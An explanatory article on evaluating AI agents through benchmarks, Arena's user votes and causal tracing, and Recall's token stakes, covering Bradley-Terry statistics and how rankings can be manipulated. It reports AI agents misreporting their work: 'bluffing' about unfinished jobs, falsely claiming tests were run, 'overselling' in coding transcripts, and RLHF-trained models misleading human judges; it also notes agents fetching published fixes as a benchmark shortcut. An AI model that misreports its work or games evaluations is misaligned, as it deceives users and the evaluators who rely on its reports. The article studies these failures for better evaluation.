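# Votes and token stakes as ways to evaluate AI agents, and how they fail

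## Four ways to find out how good an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a job instead of only answering a question. It makes a plan, calls tools such as a web browser or a command line, reads their output and decides what to do next. Companies sell many agents, and buyers and researchers want to know which ones do good work. The usual test is a fixed benchmark, in which designers choose a set of tasks in advance and a program scores the results. Some platforms instead let the public vote on what agents produce, or let people stake crypto tokens on the agents they expect to win. Both methods produce a ranking, and both give some people a reason to want a particular result.

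### Agent, harness and trace

A model by itself takes in text and puts out text. The software that turns a model into an agent is called the harness, or scaffold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) defines the harness as everything around the model: its standing instructions, the tools it can call, the way their output returns to it, and the rule for trimming the conversation when it grows too long. Definitions of "agent" vary, but most stress autonomy, goals and long tasks, according to the AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted survey of thirty agents. For testing, the simpler definition in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* is enough: evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness working together.

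A score therefore measures the model and harness together, although leaderboards often credit it to the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro under a standardised harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own. It is unclear how much of such a gap the harness causes. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses and then repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks, changing the harness typically altered about 13% of the outcomes, and so did running the same agent again. They did find real effects in particular pairings, but the direction depended on the model. One harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

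The trace is the complete record of one attempt, including every output, tool call, error and intermediate result. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent stops. A trace can end with the words "Your flight has been booked" even though the airline's database has no reservation.

A person can judge a single answer by reading it. A job of fifty steps is harder to judge, partly because mistakes compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake completes fifty steps without error about 60% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 8%. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so two agents can reach the same result by very different routes. Agents also vary from run to run. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of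 the time, so one good result is weak evidence about the next.

Agent sessions can also contain more material than almost any user will read. On the public testing platform Arena, sessions in one week of 2026 averaged about 16.5 tool calls, and about 8% of recent sessions ended with at least a million tokens (word fragments) of input in the last turn. Most users will judge the work by the finished product and the agent's own account of it, and that account can be false. Arena calls it "bluffing" when an agent leaves part of a job undone but presents the whole job as complete. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a bare pass or fail on an automatic test can also mislead, because it can reflect a shortcut, fail to predict usefulness in practice, or hide a dangerous action taken on the way to the right result.

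### One website, four methods

Suppose the owner of a bakery wants a small website with opening hours, a menu and an order form, and several agents offer to build it. Arena's *Empowering Users to Get More Done With Agent Mode* lists a small business website among the jobs people bring to agents. There are four common ways to find out which agent is best, and they differ in who sets the task, who judges, what the judge can see and what the judge gains.

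| Method | Who sets the task | Who judges | What the judge can see | What the judge gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Designers, in advance | A program | Whatever the designers told it to check | Nothing |
| Live contest | The organiser | A measured result, such as sales or profit | The result alone | Nothing |
| User vote | The user | The same user | The finished site, and as much of the trace as the user cares to read | Free use of the agents |
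| Stake | Whoever opens the market | Stakers forecast; a contest or a panel decides | Past results and reputation | Tokens, if the forecast is right |

For a fixed benchmark, the designers write the bakery's brief themselves and give it to every agent. A script then opens each finished site, fills in the order form and looks for the order in the database. WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, works similarly. Anthropic explains that it checks that an order exists because a confirmation page proves little. Such checks are cheap to run and anyone can repeat them, but they cover only what the designers foresaw. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, found that tests could require a file in a location the instructions never mentioned, so a competent agent could fail. A script also can't judge whether the site would make anyone want bread. Designers can give that question to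 a second AI model, and in November 2026 Arena reported better evaluations when an agent operated the application it was judging. An AI grader can assess open-ended work, but its verdicts may change from one run to the next.

A live contest would put every agent's site online for a month and count the paid orders. The count doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but someone still has to choose what to count. Recall, a crypto platform that runs trading contests for agents, ranks simulated trading by the final value of the portfolio. In its contests with borrowed money and real funds, it divides the annualised return by the portfolio's largest fall in value during the contest, so an agent that won under the first rule could lose under the second. Luck also affects the result, since one site may get extra orders from a week of local festivals. Many jobs, such as writing a research summary, don't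 naturally produce a number to compare.

In a user vote, the owner types the request, receives two sites from two unnamed systems and picks the better one. Arena collects votes on web development this way and uses a statistical model, Bradley-Terry, to turn the choices into scores. The judge is now the person who wants the website, and sees it much as a customer would. But the owner may never submit a test order, and will probably not notice how the site stores customers' addresses. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a piece of investor research, describes the arrangement as free use of the models in exchange for evaluations. Users get the same free use whether or not they vote carefully.

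For long agent jobs, Arena has moved away from paired votes. Its agent leaderboard, launched in June 2026, assigns models to sessions at random and compares how the sessions go. Three of the original five signals came from users: whether they approved the result, whether they praised or complained, and whether they accepted the agent's corrections. The other two were automatic checks of the trace: how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command and whether it called tools that do not exist. Arena revised the signals in November.

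Stakes work differently because the people who stake usually haven't seen the work. Before the contest begins, they commit tokens to the agent they expect to build the best bakery site. On Recall, each staked token gives one unit of voting credit, called boost, for every competition, and people who boosted a highly placed agent share a prize. The winner has to be decided some other way. If it is the site with the most orders, stakers have forecast a fact. But Recall's documentation also sketches a market for "authentic writing" in which 10,000 human evaluators choose the winner, so stakers there are forecasting other people's taste.

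### Arena and Recall

Arena is the largest working example of ranking by users. It began as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, that launched in April 2023, according to Sacra. It became a company called LMArena in 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in 2026 as it moved beyond language models. Its co-founders still run it, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*, with Anastasios Angelopoulos as chief executive, Wei-Lin Chiang as chief technology officer and Ion Stoica as chairman. In June 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations. By October it reported tens of millions of monthly visits, according to 杨 (2026), in *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资*, a news item on the Chinese site DoNews. Arena's *Product Changelog*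 dates Agent Mode, in which users hand over whole jobs, to 4 June 2026, and Arena counted 160,480 agent tasks in one week. The company charges individual users nothing and sells evaluations to AI developers, among others.

Recall pays people for backing agents that win. It is a blockchain project whose token, RECALL, is distributed by the Recall Foundation. Its introductory documents give no founding date. Recall lists ten "skill markets", two in crypto trading and the rest in skills such as JavaScript coding, empathy and persuasiveness. Its size is hard to establish because the available numbers come from its own marketing. It claims, without giving dates, 1.4 million users with activated wallets, more than 100,000 agents "already transacting", $40 million from investors and 8 million votes in its first week. The same overview says its rankings come from "8M+ evaluations" in all, which suggests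 that either few votes followed the first week or the page is out of date. None of these figures shows how many people stake on a typical contest, which matters more for the quality of a ranking. Recall is still a useful case because it makes the boldest claim for stakes, that "Every ranking is ungameable because real capital is at risk."

### Noise, invalidity and manipulation

A ranking can be wrong in three ways that people often run together.

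Noise is error from too little data. Fixed benchmarks have it too. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten runs of one unchanged agent on the same programming benchmark produced scores that varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. With votes, the noise is easy to calculate. If two agents are equally good and 100 people vote, each agent's share will fall between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases. With 10,000 voters, the range narrows to between 49% and 51%. Sacra's *Design Arena* counts roughly 492,000 votes across 106 models in Arena's web development ranking by mid-2026. That is about 9,300 votes per model, which is plenty, but only about 88 for each possible pair of models if the votes were spread evenly. A direct comparison between two models could easily be off by ten points, which is one reason to fit a single statistical model to all the votes together.

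Votes or tests are invalid when they measure the wrong thing. Suppose voters prefer the prettier bakery site even though its order form does not work. More votes would narrow the margin of error without correcting the mistake. Benchmarks can also be invalid. When Liu and Han first let their agents use the web, in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models the agents fetched the published fix for the bug they had to repair. Those scores would have measured the ability to find an answer online, so the researchers discarded the runs and cut off network access.

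Manipulation is a deliberate attempt to move the result, as when an agent's developer asks the staff to vote for it. It is easier when there are few honest votes. If 1,000 honest votes split evenly between two agents, 100 false votes raise the favoured agent's share from 50% to 54.5%. With 100,000 honest votes, the same 100 false votes raise it only to 50.05%. The usual margin of error does not reveal manipulation, because it is calculated as if every vote were sincere.

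More votes reduce noise, a better question or a better-informed judge fixes invalidity, and preventing manipulation requires some control over who votes and how often. The hard cases combine these problems. For example, a developer who learns that voters reward attractive pages can train an agent to make pages attractive and neglect the order form. Every vote for that agent is honest, and there are no fake accounts to find, but the developer has still deliberately changed the ranking by exploiting a flaw in what the votes measure.

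## How votes are turned into a ranking

On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, an average of about 100 votes for each possible pair. Arena's single statistical model compensates for this small number by estimating how a system would do against any one opponent from its results against all of them.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the method in 1952. It gives each system a single number, and the gap between two numbers fixes the chance that one system beats the other. Arena uses a scale borrowed from chess ratings. If system A has the score R_A and system B has the score R_B, the chance that a user prefers A is:

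P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Two models with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of winning. A lead of 10 points raises the higher-scored model's chance to 51.4%, a lead of 100 points raises it to 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives it odds of ten to one. Only the gaps matter, since adding 1,000 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, so a score of 1,527 has meaning only in comparison with other scores in the same table. To set the scale, Arena gives one old model a fixed score. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which that model was Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114.

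A program finds the scores that make the votes users actually cast most probable. With those scores, the formula predicts the same number of wins for each system as it actually had. The basic formula doesn't allow ties, so Arena counts every win or loss twice and every tie as one win and one loss.

The fit also uses indirect evidence. If A wins 60% of its votes against C and B wins 55%, then A is about 70 points above C and B is about 35 above. A is therefore about 35 points above B and should win about 55% of their direct comparisons, even if no user has ever seen the two side by side.

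People often call these numbers Elo scores, after the chess system with the same formula. Elo ratings change after every game, so recent games count for more. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, point out that a score updated this way can follow a changing population but never settles. Bradley-Terry gives old and new votes the same weight, which suits a model that no longer changes but is less suitable for an agent whose developer rewrites the harness every few weeks.

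The statistical model can also correct for known biases. Since March 2026 Arena has turned 10% of ordinary chats into battles between two random models, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two biases in those votes. Users favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to estimate its size and keep it out of the scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues mention a 2024 project that used the same approach to rank the components of agents (models, tools and software frameworks) jointly.

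The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a study in which Bradley-Terry was accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. When the numbers were uneven, a new model could look stronger than it was, and Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, gave more consistent results. Arena still uses Bradley-Terry, but its published code now includes a reweighting step for models with few battles.

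### Reading the error bars

If two evenly matched systems receive n direct votes, the 95% margin of error on either one's share of the wins is about 0.98 divided by the square root of n. A 10-point rating gap moves the stronger system's share from 50% to 51.4%. Shrinking the margin to 1.4 percentage points takes about 4,600 votes. Even then, a real 10-point gap would be detected only half the time, because chance pushes the observed share below its true value as often as above it. Roughly twice as many votes would raise the chance of detecting it to 80%.

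The top two models in Arena's text table were only 7 points apart in the week of 23–29 November, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly reprint of the table by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 ±10, from 4,255 votes, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520 ±5, from 28,856 votes. A 7-point lead means that about 51 users in 100 would prefer Carbon to Argon. Establishing that lead using only votes comparing the two models directly would take about 9,500 votes, more than twice as many as Carbon had received against all its opponents.

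If the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference is the square root of 10² + 5², or about 11 points. Carbon's lead is therefore 7 ± 11 points, which ranges from 4 points behind to 18 ahead. On these figures, the odds that users really prefer Carbon of the two are about eight to one. That is reasonable evidence, but not enough to justify choosing a supplier.

Arena publishes a "rank spread" beside each position to show how uncertain it is. A system's best possible rank is one plus the number of systems whose whole error interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other systems whose upper limit exceeds its lower limit. By this rule, four systems could be first. Carbon could be anywhere from first to fourth, and Gemini 4 Neon, in third place with 1,512 ±8, could be anywhere from first to at least tenth.

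A model can also fall in the ranking without getting worse. In IT之家's table for the first week of September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 1,507 points. By late November it had 1,504, a change well within the margin of error, but it ranked sixth, mostly because newer models had entered above it.

Some leads are larger. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were tied in web development, 2 points apart, but the third system was 47 points below the second. Users would prefer Opus 5.5 to the third system about 57% of the time, and the two systems' error intervals are far apart.

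Arena's table for long agent jobs also has error bars, but it ranks models by "net improvement" instead of Bradley-Terry scores. This measure combines four signals into one percentage above or below an average model. Arena treats that percentage as the causal effect of choosing one main model over another. Fable 5.2 had a clear lead in late November, with 27.4% ±3 against 19.1% ±2.1 for Opus 5.5.

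All these intervals account for random variation in which votes were collected. They assume that the votes are independent draws from one population, but as Huang and colleagues note, real votes often are not, since the same people vote many times on similar prompts.

### How a third system can reverse the order of two others

Suppose 100 customers of the bakery compare websites from three agents. Agent A's design is bold, and people either love it or hate it.

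| Customers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | A | B | C |
| 25 | B | C | A |
| 20 | C | B | A |

Adding or removing a competitor can reverse the order in which Bradley-Terry ranks two others, even if no customer changes their mind. If only A and B compete and A wins by 55 votes to 45, Bradley-Terry puts A 35 points ahead. If C then enters and every customer votes on all three pairs, A still beats B by 55 to 45 and beats C by the same margin, while B beats C by 80 to 20. In total, A has 110 wins, B has 125 and C has 65. Bradley-Terry now puts B 36 points ahead of A and predicts that customers would choose B over A about 55% of the time, although 55% of them chose A.

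This happens because the fit matches each system's predicted wins to its actual wins. When every pair meets equally often, the system with the most wins must get the highest score. This is the same as the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. A gets two points from each of 55 customers, for a total of 110. B gets one point from each of those 55, two from each of 25 others and one from each of the remaining 20, for a total of 125. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with the general result that fitting Bradley-Terry to the votes of people with different tastes amounts to ranking by Borda count.

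B may be the right winner. No customer puts B last and 45 put A last, so a baker who wants to annoy as few people as possible should choose B. But by that reasoning, B was already the better choice before C was added. The ranking of A against B depends on C, a site the baker may have no interest in buying. Social choice theorists call C an irrelevant alternative, and a rule that ignores it when ordering A and B is independent of irrelevant alternatives. Bradley-Terry lacks this property, and a developer can exploit that by entering extra models.

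Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, measured how removing one model affects a ranking, using a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models. They deleted the model with the most influence on the order of the others, along with all its votes, which made up 6.2% of the total. Twenty-eight other models changed position, one of them by ten places, and there were five changes to the membership of the top ten. Some of this is probably noise among models with nearly equal scores, and the researchers deliberately chose the worst case. Still, platforms do retire models, and the most influential ones tended to be those with the most connections to the rest.

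In MT-Bench, a set of 80 written questions with expert judges, removing the most influential model took away 30% of the comparisons but did not change the order of the other models. MT-Bench covers only six models, so its ranking had far fewer positions that could change.

### How few votes decide the top place

Rankings can also depend on a few votes. Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the votes that contributed most, and fitted the scores again to check. A vote tends to affect the scores more when its result was less expected. A model that loses to an equal opponent falls 0.5 wins short of its expected result, compared with 0.95 wins if it had a predicted 95% chance of winning.

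Removing two of the 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to swap the top two models. GPT-4-0125-preview had ranked first and GPT-4-1106-preview second. In the two removed votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to Vicuna-13b, which ranked 43rd, and to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 45th.

In May 2026, Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the method to reversed and added votes. The table shows their results for first place alongside those of Huang and colleagues, and includes two sports for comparison.

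| Data | Comparisons | Removals needed (Huang and colleagues) | Removals needed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Reversals needed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,800 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
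| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Reversing a vote takes a win from one side and gives it to the other, so it has nearly the same effect as removing two votes. The WebDev Arena row doesn't fit this pattern. If 12 reversals are enough, 179 removals seem far too many, and the search probably missed a smaller set. Both teams used approximate searches and checked what they found, so every figure is an upper limit on the true minimum.

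MT-Bench had the most robust ranking, with 2.7% of its votes having to be removed to change which model came first. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because it used expert judges and carefully written questions. A wide gap between its top two models, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, would also make the ranking robust, and such a gap is more likely with only six models from an early period. Huang and colleagues found no consistent difference between human and AI judges. The tennis ranking was nearly as robust in percentage terms, at 2.2%, but that is only six matches.

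These numbers don't show that arena rankings are close to meaningless, because a small set of results will always separate two competitors who are almost level. In the basketball row, seventeen games out of nearly 110,000 decide which team comes first, though nobody disputes the scores. Huang and colleagues also ran 100 trials in which they removed 1% of the votes at random. The Chatbot Arena leader kept its place in 77 of them, and in the other datasets the leader never lost it. The top place is therefore fairly stable under random removal, even though removing a few deliberately chosen votes can change it.

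The rest of the ranking is also more stable. Reversing 30 well-chosen votes in the Chatbot Arena data lowered Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, from 1 to about 0.985. With 64 models, that means about 15 of the 2,016 pairs changed order. Thirty random changes had almost no effect.

Error bars make a ranking harder to change, but removing a few dozen votes can still be enough. If Arena treats models with overlapping intervals as tied, changing the group in first place on the Chatbot Arena votes takes 29 removals instead of 2. On Search Arena, a set of 24,469 votes on models that search the web, it takes 25. That is fewer than the 61 needed to replace the leader, because a model joining the tie also counts as a change. Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter test, in which a model overtakes a rival only if its whole interval is above the rival's. This took about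 13 times as many changes on average as overtaking on score alone, but on the Chatbot Arena data, 19 removals were enough to make the 22nd and 23rd models trade places.

Huang and colleagues recommend collecting better votes. An arena could ask people how sure they are and give confident votes more weight, or send specialised prompts to people who know the subject. These changes would reduce noise, but the presence of system C could still determine whether A or B ranks higher, because that effect depends on the counting rule.

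### Other ways to count

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) proposes treating each task as a voter. A task needs to supply only a ranking of the agents, from best to worst, or a winner for each pair. If the agents build websites for a bakery, one voter could be the number of paid orders, another the loading time and a third the owner's own preference. No one has to decide how many orders a second of loading time is worth, but the votes don't record the size of a win. An agent that brings in one more order than its rival gets the same vote on that task as one that brings in a thousand more.

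The evaluator then has to pick a voting rule, and no rule has every desirable property. A Condorcet winner is a candidate that beats each of the others head to head, as A does in the bakery contest. Several established rules always choose the Condorcet winner when there is one, so they would put A first with or without C. The Borda count might not, but it has population consistency, which means that if two separate groups of voters choose the same winner, pooling their votes can't change the result. There is a theorem that no rule with a definite winner can guarantee both properties.

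Lanctot and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary pentathlon. Agent C beats both A and B in most of the five events, so a Condorcet rule picks C, but Elo and the Borda count both tie A and C.

The theorem doesn't apply to their preferred rule because that rule allows the winner to be a lottery over agents. The rule is based on a game in which two players each secretly name an agent, and the player whose agent wins the head-to-head vote collects the margin of victory. The best strategy in that game is called a maximal lottery, and an agent's share of the lottery is the probability of naming it under that strategy. In the bakery contest, the best strategy is always to name A. If three agents beat each other in a circle by equal margins, as in rock, paper, scissors, each gets a one-third share. Bradley-Terry would give all three the same score and wrongly predict an even match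 between rock and scissors. To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the winners and play the game again with the remaining agents.

Maximal lotteries satisfy both the Condorcet condition and population consistency, and adding near-copies of an agent doesn't distort the result. In one of the tests, on a complex seven-player game, the voting approach predicted results better than Elo did. However, maximal lotteries have drawbacks for a platform like Arena. A Condorcet winner gets all the probability in the lottery whether it wins by 51 to 49 or by 90 to 10, so the result doesn't show how far ahead the leader is. The method also depends on the direct margin between each pair, whereas Bradley-Terry can use results against other opponents. With about 100 votes per pair, a system that users prefer 51% of the time would appear to lose about four times in ten. Removing an agent can also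 change the result when preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where rock wins if paper is removed.

Game-theoretic reweighting addresses a different problem, the mix of prompts. Liu and colleagues propose it in *Re-evaluating open-ended evaluation of large language models* (ICLR 2025). Their concern, as Fleisig and colleagues summarise it, is that developers can train models to specialise in whatever skills users' prompts over-represent. Suppose 80 of 100 prompts ask for jokes and 20 ask for code, and system A wins every joke while system B wins every piece of code. Bradley-Terry puts A about 240 points ahead. If 20 prompts had asked for jokes and 80 for code, B would lead by the same margin, even though neither system had changed.

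An older method, Nash averaging, shows how reweighting can work. One imaginary player picks an agent, and an opponent picks the tasks on which that agent does badly. The opponent gains nothing from having 80 near-identical jokes to choose from, so it puts half its weight on jokes and half on code. A and B therefore tie, and adding more such jokes would not change that.

Lanctot and colleagues find three problems with Nash averaging, which newer versions may or may not share. It needs scores that are comparable across tasks. It can give most tasks no weight, so that a few hard ones decide the ranking. It is also very sensitive to which agents take part, so it does not solve the problem of irrelevant alternatives.

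Ignoring repetition can also discard evidence about what users want. If 80% of users really do want jokes, A is the better product for most of them, but a method that ignores repetition still rates the two systems equal. Lanctot and colleagues let whoever runs the evaluation set the weight of each task, and that person then has to defend the choice.

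## What a person's verdict on an agent's work measures

Every way of counting votes assumes that the votes reflect quality. But when a bakery owner approves a website that an agent built, the approval could mean that the site works, that the owner likes it, or that it looks finished. The site works if it takes orders and stores them where the owner can find them. The owner may like it because it suits their taste and the agent's messages were friendly and confident. It may look finished because it has a page for everything in the brief and the agent's closing report lists no unfinished work.

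Attractive, complete sites are usually also correct, so votes carry information about correctness. But an owner may vote for an incorrect site, because they can see at a glance whether it is attractive and complete but have to do some work to find out whether it is correct.

### An agent that claims checks it never ran

Suppose the agent claims in its last message that it placed five test orders and all five arrived, when in fact it placed none. If the order form works anyway, an owner who approves is right that the site works but wrong to believe the agent tested it. If the form is broken, the owner finds out when customers complain, long after voting. In both cases, the data shows the same approval as it would for an agent that did the tests.

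An agent that lies about running tests can win more approvals than an honest competitor. Suppose owners approve 80% of jobs when the agent reports successful tests, 70% when it admits that it ran none, and none when they catch it lying. The lying agent then gets more approvals as long as owners catch fewer than one lie in eight. To catch a lie, owners would have to test the work themselves or check the trace and notice that no test command was run.

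Real agents do make such claims. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers 8,600 transcripts from a public dataset of coding sessions called SWE-chat and from the researchers' own work. A language model judged each transcript for "overselling", which includes declaring unfinished tasks done and concealing errors, and found severe cases in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. To count as severe, the behaviour had to be blatant and persistent, show malicious intent or have significant consequences, so the 1.8% leaves out ordinary exaggeration. At the same rate, the 128,244 agent sessions that Arena counted in one week of 2026 would include about 2,300 severe cases.

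*Agents of Chaos* describes a smaller and more hostile test, in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks working with agents and trying to break them. In several cases, agents reported that a task was complete when the system's state contradicted the report.

### How well preference tracks correctness

The best-known evidence in favour of ordinary voters comes from the founders of Arena. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2024) gave Berkeley graduate students 160 pairs of answers that users had already voted on. The students did not know which models had written the answers, and they spent three to five minutes on each pair, checking facts on the web. They agreed with the original voters 72% to 83% of the time, which is not far below the rate at which two students agreed with each other, about 79% to 90%.

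That comparison was fairly easy because it set GPT-4 Turbo against two much weaker models. Two people who each preferred the stronger model 80% of the time, for unrelated reasons, would still agree on 68% of the pairs. The answers were also short enough to check in a few minutes, unlike most agents' work.

People judge answers less accurately when a model has learned to win their approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong, Khan and colleagues trained models on human approval, then gave people between three and ten minutes to judge the models' answers. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it made people more likely to accept wrong answers, by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming problems. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the judges thought to run. A bakery owner who submits one test order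 could miss a fault in the same way.

Systems that use tools give voters more signs of quality to judge by. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu, King and colleagues, 2025), a study of votes on models that search the web, found that users preferred answers with more citations. Citations that did not support the claim beside them helped about as much as citations that did. Voters apparently took the presence of sources as evidence of research and did not open them.

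Even experts can misjudge how much a tool has helped them. Becker, Rush, Barnes and Rein (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomly decided whether 16 programmers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools are long out of date, but better ones won't necessarily correct programmers' misjudgement of their own work.

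### Length, formatting and tone

Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data, claims that the quickest ways to climb a voted leaderboard are longer answers, heavy formatting, emojis and flattery. It cites its experience but gives no measurements, and it has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid voters judge poorly. Arena's own data support at least the claim about length.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Does style matter?*, extended the Bradley-Terry model with terms for style:

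log-odds that A beats B = (quality of A − quality of B) + b₁ × (difference in length) + b₂ × (difference in headings) + b₃ × (difference in lists) + b₄ × (difference in bold text)

The program estimates the qualities and the b's together from the votes. If long answers win more often than their models' other results would predict, b₁ rises and the estimated quality of those models falls. The estimate was 0.249 for length and below 0.04 for each of the three kinds of formatting. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival therefore gained about 43 points on Arena's scale, enough to raise its share of the votes in an even contest from 50% to 56%. With the correction, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena made the corrected ranking its default in 2025.

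A drawback of the correction is that a longer answer may cover something the short one missed, and the model cannot distinguish that extra length from padding. The correction also works only for features that a program can count. The false report of five test orders adds about a dozen words and no headings, so style control would barely reduce its advantage.

Tone is harder to measure. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had models write more and less assertive answers and found that people noticed fewer of the factual errors in the more assertive ones. Arena experimented in 2025 with corrections for emojis and emotional tone, and since July 2026 it has published a ranking that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference. Neither method tests whether the bakery owner's order form works.

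### Careless votes

Some voters barely look at the work they judge. If they choose at random, their votes mostly narrow the gaps between models and add noise, but don't otherwise change the order. For example, if one vote in ten is random, a model that would have won 64% of its votes wins 62.6%, and its 100-point lead shrinks to about 89 points.

Careless votes can't be assumed to cancel out when they fall unevenly or the models are close together. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, replaced some of the votes in Chatbot Arena data with poor ones. When 10% of the votes came from apathetic or hostile voters, a model could move by up to five places. Careless voters also have habits, such as preferring the left-hand answer, which Arena has had to correct for, and the effects of these habits don't average out as random votes do.

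Voters who choose at random are hard to identify and remove. They stand out on questions with known answers because they are often wrong. But when the request is for a pretty website, a random vote can look the same as a vote from someone with unusual taste, and Zhao and colleagues point out that even attentive people disagree about such requests. Discarding votes that differ from the majority would therefore also discard the votes of people with different tastes.

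### Why Arena stopped using paired votes for agents

The problems above get worse as jobs get longer. Arena explains that in Agent Mode, a user works with one agent in a single thread that can run to hundreds of turns. To compare two agents the old way, the bakery owner would have to manage two website projects at once and correct each separately. After the first few corrections, the two agents would no longer be doing the same job. One vote at the end would also leave out most of what happened during the job.

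Arena still uses paired votes where comparison is quick. Since October 2026, it has shown Agent Mode users two images side by side for some requests and asked them to pick one.

A user who works with only one agent doesn't see what another agent would have done. Arena compensates by comparing sessions across users, using a method it calls causal tracing.

### How causal tracing works

Arena picks the main model at random when a session starts and does not tell the user which one it is. If users chose their own model, those with the hardest jobs might pick the most expensive one, making it look worse than it is. Random assignment gives every model the same mix of jobs on average. Arena reports that in one week, 17.5% of agent tasks were code writing, 10.8% were research and 10.6% were planning or brainstorming, so each model should have received roughly those shares.

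Arena then takes an outcome Y from each session for each signal, for example 1 if the user approved the result and 0 if not. The effect of a model m is the average outcome when Arena assigns m, minus the average over a baseline mix of models. While only the main model varies, the formula is:

effect of m = E[Y | model m] − Σⱼ qⱼ × E[Y | model j]

Here E[Y | model m] is the expected outcome with model m, and qⱼ is model j's share of the baseline. Arena normally gives all models equal shares.

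Suppose users approve 70% of the sites built with model A, 60% with B and 50% with C. The baseline is 60%, so A scores +10 points, B scores 0 and C scores −10. Arena may not send each model the same number of sessions. If A received half and B and C a quarter each, the plain average would be 62.5%, which is too high because A is over-represented. Arena corrects for this by weighting each session by the model's baseline share divided by its probability of assignment, which brings the average back to 60%. It also gives recent sessions more weight, which suits agents that change from month to month.

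If a model D with 80% approval joins, the baseline rises to 65%. A drops from +10 to +5 although its work hasn't changed, and B also drops by 5 points. If Arena doesn't rescale the signals, a newcomer therefore can't reverse the order of A and B, although it could under Bradley-Terry.

Arena calculates the effects separately for each signal and averages them to get the "net improvement" in its headline table. The signals have changed since June:

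| Signal at launch | How Arena counted it in June 2026 | In the index of 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for the task | Same idea, with the name Task Completion |
| Praise vs. complaint | A success if the user's messages contain more praise than complaints | No change |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after a correction | Every turn that Arena can judge, with more weight on repeated corrections |
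| Bash recovery | The number of further commands an agent needed after a failed one, with a penalty for giving up | Failures per command, with the name Bash Reliability |
| Tool hallucination | A failure if the agent called a tool that does not exist | No longer in the index |

Bash is the command line the agent uses to run programs. Arena found that its old rules for detecting failed commands sometimes flagged harmless results, such as a search that found nothing, and missed errors that other commands hid. Since 12 October, an AI judge has decided whether a command failed and whether the agent was to blame.

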